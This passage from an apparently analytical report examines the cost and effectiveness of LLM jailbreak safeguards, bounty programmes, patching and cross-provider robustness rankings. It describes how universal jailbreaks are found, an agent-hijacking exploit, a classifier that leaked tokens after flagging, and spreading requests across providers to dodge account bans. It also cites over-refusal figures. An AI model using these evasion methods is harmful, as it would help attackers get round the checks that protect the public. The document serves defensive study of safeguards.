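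Providers can reduce the cost of review by, for example, adding a second automated check. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, at a cost of under $400. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both wrongly flag the same innocent chemistry questions, many more false alarms will reach reviewers.

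A provider can also review accounts instead of single queries. An attacker who keeps trying sets off many alarms, while an innocent user rarely sets off more than one. If the 10 million queries come from 500,000 people who ask 20 questions each, and false alarms are random, fewer than one innocent person a day will set off three. The true number would be higher because false alarms cluster among people like toxicologists, who often ask about toxins. OpenAI does something similar for accounts it considers high-risk. Its monitors use more context for these users, and Astra refuses a wider range of their requests.

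Better classifiers also reduce the work of human review. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports early tests of an OpenAI classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. It flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, so human reviewers had about half as much to look through. This tool screens pictures rather than conversations with a language model, but fewer false alarms reduce review work in both cases.

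### Why dollars alone mislead

The newest of Anthropic's four systems used 96.5% less compute than the oldest and had 73% fewer serious weaknesses per million attack queries. A researcher who recorded only spending on compute would find that Anthropic's model became harder to attack as spending fell.

With a given design, more compute increased robustness. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, and the rate of serious weaknesses halved. But later designs provided much more robustness per unit of compute, and in the raw figures that improvement outweighs the effect of using more compute.

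*Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and the compute figures leave out their salaries, the experiments and the red team's time. Anthropic in effect replaced a running cost with a one-off cost. Suppose the new design cost $5 million to develop. The provider in the example above would save about $23,000 a day in compute and recover that money in about seven months. A provider with ten times the traffic would need three weeks, and one with a tenth of the traffic about six years. Large providers therefore have much more reason to do this kind of engineering, and small ones may do better to wait for someone to publish the method.

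A study of spending therefore has to count development costs as well as compute. It also has to record over-refusal, because otherwise the prototype that refused 44% of traffic would appear cost-effective.

### What the classifiers don't cover

Both of Anthropic's papers are about weapons that can cause mass casualties. A classifier that detects requests about nerve agents does not stop requests about fraud, which helps explain the gap Davies reported between biological misuse and other harmful content.

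Covering more kinds of harm takes more compute and blocks more legitimate requests. If a provider built a classifier for each of ten kinds of harm, and each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of traffic, the total would be 0.5%, or 50,000 requests a day in the example above. For some kinds of harm, many more legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. Security staff, for instance, often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks in OpenAI's tests. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected defenders wider access, it completed 92%. The difference indicates how much of this work the ordinary safeguards block for defenders outside the programme.

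Over-refusal can also rise in one domain while it falls overall. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse harmless requests in general, but Astra's over-refusal rate on harmless biology questions was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for Sol. This increase came with a drop in the share of severe biological requests handled unsafely, from 5.7% for Sol to 0.2% for Astra.

Monitoring coverage also varies between products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI monitored most internal and external uses of its models by November 2026. Its agent monitoring excludes one of its older programming interfaces, which doesn't let Astra reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

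Finally, a good classifier only helps if the software around it works. During Anthropic's 2025 test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the system had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, so spending more on training it would not have helped.

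## Do red-teaming, bounties and patching make models more robust?

Anthropic invited people to attack its 2025 system and learned that the system kept sending text after the alarm went off. Finding such a flaw can make a model more robust only if the developer then repairs it. Repairs usually stop the attack that prompted them, and repeated rounds of testing and repair have made some safeguards against biological misuse much harder to break. This process has achieved less in cybersecurity, where government testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in mid-2026, often within hours.

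### From report to repair

Developers don't always act on what testing finds. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave described telling several developers about universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI considered severe. One treated such a finding as its top priority, while another replied that it was "not on our roadmap". FAR.AI's work was presumably just as good in both cases, but only the first developer's models could have become more robust as a result.

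For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI set out a procedure for acting on reports:

1. Collect possible jailbreaks from a bounty programme, social media and customers' biology queries.
2. Check that each one can be reproduced and that the safeguards really missed it.
3. Patch the automated systems, change the written policy or retrain the model.
4. Update the safety tests and review the repair.

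The second step matters because many reports are minor. Before the release, 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions. Only 16 submissions exceeded its risk thresholds, and for each, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Another 25 were complaints about over-refusal. A provider that cited all 179 submissions as a measure of its safety work would greatly exaggerate how many weaknesses it had repaired.

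OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI found and blocked a jailbreak before releasing the model in July 2026. OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 such chips running for a year. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without a jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added further protections, it ran the attack again and the attack never succeeded.

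At an assumed price of one dollar per chip-hour, the searches would have cost about $700,000. Dividing this by the fall from 10% to zero would not give a meaningful cost of robustness, because the $700,000 covers the whole campaign and the fall is the result for a single attack.

Fixes can also disappear when a provider trains its next model, much as later training undid some of Tulu 3's robustness. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as well as new automated attacks.

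### The value of a fast fix

A quick repair raises the attacker's cost even if the next flaw is just as easy to find:

attacker's cost per day of access = hours to find a jailbreak / days it keeps working

Suppose a jailbreak takes 24 hours to find. If it works for 30 days, the attacker spends 48 minutes of work for each day of access. If the provider fixes it after one day, that rises to 24 hours, or 30 times as much.

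In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Its testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which let them take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. This combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

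Fast repairs only help against attacks that the provider knows about. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly may be able to go on using it for months, which is one reason for providers to search customers' traffic for jailbreaks as well as pay for reports of them.

### Testing with government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute attributes recent progress in safeguards partly to companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. From May to August 2025, its own testers attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards in four rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. The testing led to more than a dozen detailed reports. The testers found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them.

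Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful text in or out unchecked, so a better classifier wouldn't have helped. To fix others, OpenAI trained its classifiers further and tested them against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Outsiders would have had a harder time than the institute's testers, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers and let them read its monitor's reasoning. In a separate trial, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its staff banned every active tester.

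CAISI and the UK institute also tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying type of weakness, not just that one attack. The testers also built a program that repeatedly refined a weaker jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic found that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws that take time and inside knowledge to detect.

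The results for GPT-5.6 a year later were less encouraging. Four private red-teaming organisations tested its safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. But the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests. Many took only hours to develop, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix these too, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones. A provider can therefore truthfully report that it has dealt with every known finding even though another expert team may find a new jailbreak within hours.

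The institute's testers had inside access in both years, so access alone doesn't explain why cyber safeguards remained easier to break. A likelier reason is that harmful cyber requests closely resemble legitimate ones. Years of repairing biological safeguards may therefore do little to strengthen cyber safeguards.

### Does the next flaw take longer to find?

Software engineers have long used test results to estimate how many flaws remain in a program. If they fix each flaw that testers find, fewer are left, and the next one should take longer to find. They call this reliability growth. One of the oldest models, published by Jelinski and Moranda in 1972, assumes that a program starts with N flaws that are all equally easy to find. After k repairs,

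expected hours to the next find = 1 / (φ × (N − k))

where φ is the chance per hour of finding any particular flaw. With ten flaws and a φ of 2%, the first find takes five hours on average, the sixth takes ten and the last takes fifty.

Suppose a red team looks for universal jailbreaks, and the provider fixes each one before the team continues. The first four searches take 2, 5, 11 and 24 hours. Each takes a little over twice as long as the previous one, so if the pattern continued, the fifth would take about 55 hours. If the searches were all equally difficult, there would be about a 4% chance of a steady rise, because only one of the 24 possible orders of four different times rises throughout. The series is therefore fairly good evidence that finding jailbreaks became harder for this team.

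It is much weaker evidence of how hard the next search will be, because each search depends heavily on luck. If waiting times follow the exponential distribution, the standard assumption for random events, a single find after 24 hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from 8 to about 470 hours (a 90% interval). The series also doesn't show how many flaws are left. The Jelinski–Moranda model fits these four search times best when the total number of flaws, N, is 4, which would mean that the provider had fixed every flaw. That is implausible, because the UK institute has broken every system it has tested.

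The series also doesn't prove that the repairs made the model harder to break. A team usually tries its most promising ideas first, so if it gets no credit for submitting the same jailbreak twice, it will find new ones more slowly even if the provider repairs nothing. A fresh team of similar skill could test this by attacking both the original and the repaired version. If it needs about 2 hours to break the original and 24 to break the repaired version, the repairs probably worked, but if it breaks both in 2 hours, the original team had run out of ideas.

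Real attackers also improve. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks. Better attack methods increase φ in the formula. If φ doubles while the provider removes half the flaws, finding the next flaw takes as long as before.

Universal jailbreaks also became harder to find in Anthropic's successive classifiers, but the company redesigned the system between tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to patching. The UK institute's 40-fold rise in expert hours likewise comes from comparing two different systems.

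### Patching one attack or a whole class

The main objection to patching is that a provider may block the reported attack and leave similar ones open. Claude Fable 5 is a good example. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to the Miami Herald, CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier also wrongly blocked routine coding requests more often, and those requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

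Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how Fable 5 handles other techniques. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 already known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall writes for 0DIN, a bounty company with a commercial interest in such findings. In a case like this, a provider losing customers every day has a strong reason to fix exactly what the government asks about and leave broader repairs for later.

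Hall's figures also suggest that known attacks gradually stop working. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because the suspension cut short 0DIN's testing of Fable 5. But 0DIN already had these attacks, so the decline doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one.

Some patches protect against attacks they weren't built on. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a method in which a program uses a few examples of a new jailbreak to generate many similar attacks, and developers then train a classifier on those attacks. This greatly reduced the success of attacks like the examples and of attacks outside that group, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The generated attacks were important for protecting against new jailbreaks. The results are encouraging, but the 2024 benchmark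 doesn't include attacks people have invented since.

A provider can check its own patches with held-out attacks. Suppose a reported jailbreak and ten variants of it each succeed 80% of the time, and the developers see only the reported one. If their patch cuts its success rate to 1% and the variants' to 10%, they have repaired most of the class. If the variants still succeed 75% of the time, the patch mainly blocks the reported attack. Testers should also include unrelated attacks, because results on the ten variants don't measure robustness to other classes of attack.

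Once developers have studied why a held-out attack worked and trained against it, a good score on that attack is no longer evidence that the repair generalises. Providers therefore need a continuing supply of new attacks, which is a good reason to keep paying outside testers after the easy flaws are gone.

### What a bounty price reveals

Bounty programmes can supply new attacks quite cheaply because most entrants win nothing. Anthropic offered a reward of up to $15,000 (MSPowerUser, *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*) for breaking its prototype classifiers, which withstood thousands of hours of attack. A later public challenge had 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, or about $160 per participant. One team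 passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system, giving participants early access to it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a continuing programme that also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attackers, which helps to show whether a jailbreak that works in a test would survive in ordinary use. In 2026, Anthropic added a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Without such a scale, a count of jailbreaks may not distinguish minor findings from serious ones.

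OpenAI has raised its prizes for jailbreaks. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and it soon made the same offer for GPT-5. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the prize at $25,000 but required the jailbreak to work on only five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

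OpenAI sets the bounty and may have raised it because too few people were applying or because a jailbreak of a more capable model would do more damage, so the increase is not proof that the models became more than twice as hard to break. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may never learn whether anyone has won.

Nor does an unclaimed prize of $50,000 mean that a jailbreak costs at least $50,000 to find. For someone who expects to be paid only if they succeed,

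worthwhile hours = chance of winning × prize / value of an hour's work

An expert who values their time at $150 an hour and sees a 10% chance of winning the $50,000 prize should spend at most 33 hours on it. Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Three 40-hour weeks would cost $18,000 at the same rate, so the prize could go unclaimed even though a determined attacker could break the model for much less than $50,000.

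Providers that offer bounties also compete with other buyers for jailbreaks. The Cognitive Revolution compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and that attackers may pay for. If a criminal group offered $200,000 for a jailbreak, a $50,000 bounty would attract mainly people who wouldn't sell to criminals, and the most dangerous findings might never reach the provider.

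## Are the models of providers that invest more harder to break?

A provider sets its own bounties, but outside testers can attack several providers' models in the same way and compare what it takes to break them. The differences are large. In the most detailed test that names the companies, models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack, while the testers broke Google's for an average of $278 and SpaceX's for $58. The testers attribute the stronger models' resistance to sustained investment in safeguards. They are probably right, but no provider publishes what it spends on resisting attacks, so the only evidence is the safeguards that outsiders can see and what testers have learned while working with the companies.

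### Expert hours

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute measured the 40-fold rise in expert time described earlier (from ten minutes to over seven hours) by attacking two systems with requests about biological misuse. They broke the first with a publicly known jailbreak but had to invent a new one for the second. Despite the extra hours, the new jailbreak worked only about as well as the known one. The institute doesn't name the systems or their makers, so outsiders can't match the result to a company's spending.

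Differences between providers at a single point in time are smaller but still considerable. Davies, whose team does this testing, said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and those of others about five hours. He also called expert time a "pretty rough metric", and the length of a single search depends heavily on luck. If two models are equally hard to break and search times follow the exponential distribution, there is an 18% chance that one search will take at least ten times as long as the other. For a 40-fold gap, the chance is about 5%. The institute has tested more than 30 systems, so its conclusions have a broader basis than these examples, but the published times alone leave some doubt about whether the tenfold gap reflects a real difference between models.

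Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. But the institute's testers broke some poorly defended closed models about as quickly as open-weight ones. Keeping a model's parameters secret can therefore let a provider add stronger safeguards, but does little to protect the model without them.

FAR.AI's tests of two leading Chinese models, both with downloadable weights, fit this pattern. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly and up to 99.4% of those made with a jailbreak. Kimi's developers had evidently trained it to refuse harmful requests, but this training gave it almost no protection against jailbreaks.

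### Are the robust models simply the more capable ones?

The companies with the most money for safeguards also tend to build the most capable models, so capability could explain any apparent effect of investment. The UK institute checked this with data from a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI models in a range of situations. It compared the average success rate of selected attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

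A straight-line relationship with capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The correlation was about 0.31, so more capable models were only somewhat harder to attack.

Investment is only one possible contributor to the other 90%, which also includes chance, the choice of attacks, GPQA's flaws as a measure of capability, and every other difference between companies. The 10% may overstate the effect of capability. Developers of highly capable models have more reason to defend them, so part of the correlation could come from extra safety work.

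### How FAR.AI compared four providers

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it names the models. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies through the interfaces that paying developers use. They collected 67 types of jailbreak technique, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of the attacks adapted to the model's answers.

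The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers sent each request ten times, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

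Trying every combination on every request would have taken over two million tests, so the researchers used three stages:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per domain, and keep it for that domain if it works on at least half.
2. Try the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, again keeping those that work on at least half.
3. Try the survivors on all 72 requests. A combination that works on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak.

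| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built combinations | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |

In the first stage, Claude and GPT ran with less reasoning, which should have made them easier to break, but no attack succeeded. The companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 combinations.

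The gap between the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, depends on the method of attack. About 1 in 16 random combinations was universal on Grok, compared with about 1 in 56 on Gemini. With the expert's combinations, one or two tries would usually be enough for either model. On both models, the expert and the random search succeeded most in the same domains, which suggests that low-effort random testing is a good way to locate weak points.

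Grading errors probably made all the models look more robust than they were. An answer counted as a successful attack only if an automated grader judged it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers and agreed with the grader on 89%. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes.

A jailbreak had to score at least 75% to count as universal, but the grader missed a third of the successes in biology. If it did so for every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify. The miss rate can't have been that uniform, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the missed successes make the absence of such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini weaker evidence of robustness. This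 problem is less serious for Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI's staff checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models and, after reviewing their disagreements with the grader, found no successful attacks that it had missed.

### What a $58 jailbreak costs an attacker

The figures of $58 and $278 come from a simple division:

average cost = money spent testing the model / universal jailbreaks found

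The researchers therefore spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini. The average cost per universal jailbreak was almost five times as high for Gemini because Grok had 3.5 times as many of them and the search against Gemini cost more in total.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on 103:

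expected cost = price per test × tests per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

tests per combination = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

Here s is the average chance that a combination passes the screening. The researchers chose 103 because it is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. Redundancy is 1 if the successful combinations are completely different, and higher if they are variations on a single idea. An attacker is more likely to quickly find one of ten separate weaknesses than a single weakness with ten variations.

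Suppose a test costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the screening, one in 40 combinations is universal, and redundancy is 2. Each combination then takes 17.5 tests on average, so the expected cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 40 × 2 = $28. Without the screening, the attacker would run all 103 tests on every combination and pay about $165.

The two methods can give very different results for the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, which makes cyberattacks its weakest domain. The longer formula gives $206, the highest cost among the four domains in which the testers broke it. The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the prices, because it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first.

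When a search finds no working combination, the formula needs a further assumption, because the attacker might never succeed. Timm and colleagues use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If n independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, for example, the limit is 0.3%, because a higher chance would very likely have produced at least one success. An attacker should therefore expect to try at least 333 combinations. The researchers' version of this calculation gives a lower bound of $14,200.

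This lower bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so it would be the same for a model that costs $15,000 to break and one that costs $15 million. It also applies only to FAR.AI's kind of search. OpenAI reports that the UK institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks when testing GPT-5.6, many within hours. At $150 an hour, ten hours of such work would cost $1,500, about a tenth of the lower bound.

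### Do other tests agree?

Other tests also mostly put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top. Cisco compared 15 closed models and found that single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. When attackers could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 11% and 25%, compared with 88% for the worst model. In August 2026, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) added Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Cisco and F5 sell security products, so they have an interest in finding vulnerable models, but no obvious interest in which company comes last.

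Newer models show a smaller gap. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Google may have improved its safeguards since FAR.AI's test, but the way FAR.AI counts successes also makes differences look larger. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each request to one model and a 60% chance on each request to another, its chance of counting as universal, which requires success on at least 75% of 72 requests, is about 89% on the first model and 0.6% on the second.

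Patient people can still break the stronger providers' models. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), all four platforms produced a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours when the investigators tested them in spring 2026. The public summary doesn't match results to platforms, so readers can't use it to check FAR.AI's ranking. It does suggest that the best safeguards add hours of work for a determined person, as the UK institute also found.

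FAR.AI's ranking also leaves out over-refusal. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 360 requests when the researchers made them directly, but a system that blocked every question about chemistry would do equally well. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives some reason for concern. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless biology prompts in SecureBio's benchmark in October 2026, before its score jumped to 57% in early November. The other models' results mostly stayed flat. Such a jump can quickly make a comparison out of date, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

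Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for over-refusal by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because they concern things that almost everyone condemns. The index includes a test with common jailbreaks, but a higher combined score could mean that a company's models became more robust or only that they became less restrictive. A study of investment would therefore need the two parts separately.

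### Does investment explain the ranking?

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered defences with ChatGPT agent two months later. The budgets for this work are not public. The nearest thing to a published budget is Anthropic's 6% share of compute for safety research, which excludes its classifiers.

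Inferring a company's safety effort from its model's safeguards can be circular. If an observer treats good safeguards as evidence of heavy investment, the companies counted as heavy investors will tend to have robust models. A company that spent just as much on classifiers that failed would look as if it hadn't tried. The inference is safer if the observer identifies the safeguards without relying on how well the model resists jailbreaks.

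FAR.AI's data allow a rough comparison. The researchers made their harmful requests directly and recorded what share the provider's systems rejected before the model began to answer. The table compares that share with the expected cost of a universal jailbreak, calculated with the longer formula. "None" means that the researchers found no universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Grok 4.5 (SpaceX) |
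|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100%, none | 90%, none | 99%, none | 82%, none |
| Chemical | 100%, none | 1%, none | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, none | 11%, none | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
| Explosives | 100%, none | 8%, none | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 100%, none | 88%, none | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |

The researchers found no universal jailbreak wherever a provider blocked more than 80% of direct requests. In eight of the other eleven cases, they found at least one. The remaining three are GPT-5.6 Sol's chemical, nuclear and explosives cases. OpenAI rarely blocked requests in these domains at this stage, but the researchers still found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI must have other effective safeguards there, such as better-trained refusals or checks on the answers.

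Differences in talent or capability between companies can't explain why a single model is more robust in one domain than another. Gemini blocked nearly all biological requests but no cyber requests, and the testers found universal jailbreaks only where blocking was rare. Davies's gap between five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content also comes from a single model, and he attributes it to dedicated investment. Neither comparison is perfect, because harmful cyber requests resemble legitimate ones more closely than harmful biological requests do. A provider might therefore need to spend more on cyber safeguards to achieve the same robustness.

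Two versions of Grok allow a similar comparison over time. The expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. If the two models had been equally vulnerable and the ten jailbreaks independent, the chance that all ten would work only on the older model would be about one in a thousand. But the jailbreaks may have been variations on one idea, in which case SpaceX might have needed to fix only one weakness. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. The gain in robustness therefore probably came from something specific to biology, and evidently not from a general improvement in the model. Without knowing what SpaceX changed, one can't tell whether the gain took a large budget or a week's work.

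Factors other than spending could explain the differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI may have more skilled safeguard teams or have learned more from their longer experience. Product decisions also affect robustness. Cisco found that turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation by 45 percentage points. A model could therefore lose most of its robustness in a faster mode without reasoning, even if the company's safety budget stays the same.

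Companies can also invest in defences that a particular test doesn't cover. Google's adversarial training of Gemini against prompt injection was substantial safety work, but FAR.AI tested only jailbreaks. Google could have spent more than Anthropic on resisting attacks overall and still done worse on this leaderboard. Lack of money is an unlikely reason for the missing cyber safeguards, since Google's parent company is one of the richest in the world. How a company allocates its safety budget may matter as much as the total.

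Four companies are too few to separate these influences statistically. Suppose all four published their spending, and the two with robust models, Anthropic and OpenAI, had spent the most. Even if spending had no effect, that would happen by chance one time in six. Controlling for other differences would make the problem worse. An equation with a constant and three factors, such as spending, capability and experience, can fit any four results perfectly unless two of the factors overlap completely. The fit would therefore be no evidence that any of the factors mattered.

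The testers know more than their published numbers show, which is a good reason to take their explanation seriously. The UK institute has worked with the leading companies to find and fix weaknesses, so its staff have seen which safeguards made attacks harder. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's findings led both OpenAI and Google to make fixes. The drawback of this cooperation is that FAR.AI is partly judging safeguards it helped to improve. Still, it ran the same 1,500 combinations against every company's model, and other testers' rankings are broadly similar.

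A company at the bottom can apparently improve quickly. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a security score of 93 to the 98 of the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. This fits FAR.AI's view that weaker providers can catch up by adopting published defences, and makes a lasting shortage of talent or experience a less convincing explanation for weak defences. But the ranking is only one vendor's index, and a company can raise its score by training against familiar attacks. FAR.AI would need to test the newer Grok with new attacks to show that it has become much harder to break.

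### Attackers can choose the weakest provider

Even a provider with excellent safeguards may do little to stop an attacker who can use a rival's model instead. If several models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose,

attacker's cost = the lowest cost of breaking any of those models

By FAR.AI's averages, an attacker who would accept any of the four models could break one for $58, the cost for SpaceX's model. Making Claude ten times harder to break would not have changed that. If SpaceX had matched Anthropic, the attacker's cost would have risen to $278, the cost for Google's model. It would have exceeded $14,000 only if Google had matched Anthropic too. Improving the weakest model would therefore have been the most useful change against such an attacker.

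A model's weak safeguards matter only if the model is capable enough to help with the attack. If only Claude could help with a particular cyberattack, Grok's weak safeguards would make no difference, and Claude's safeguards would provide the adaptation buffer described earlier until a less protected model became capable enough.

Moving between providers can also help attackers avoid detection. Suppose each provider closes an account after 20 suspicious requests. An attacker who sends 15 to each of four providers can make 60 attempts without losing an account. If the providers shared their alerts, they could stop that attacker after 20, but they would need to match accounts across companies and protect the privacy of innocent users whose requests set off false alarms.

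The provider that pays for better safeguards doesn't receive all the benefits, and some of the harm it prevents on its own platform may move elsewhere. It still has reasons to invest, since it can face lawsuits or bad publicity when someone misuses its model, even if a rival's safeguards are weak. But the companies with the weakest safeguards may also be the least inclined to invest more, even though additional spending might prevent the most harm there.

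As a remedy, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all frontier providers, under which no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably produce harmful help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends monitoring models' reasoning and internal signals, filtering requests and answers independently, training models to put the provider's instructions first, and testing combinations of attacks. At least some leading companies already use these defences, so a latecomer could avoid much of the research cost. Governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, which would give providers with weaker defences a financial reason to meet it.

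Weaknesses in competing models matter less for prompt injection because the victim, not the attacker, chooses the model. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page can't make a visitor switch to a less secure assistant. If a provider makes its assistant resistant to such instructions, its customers are safer even when other companies do nothing.

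## How could a provider measure the return on its own safety spending?

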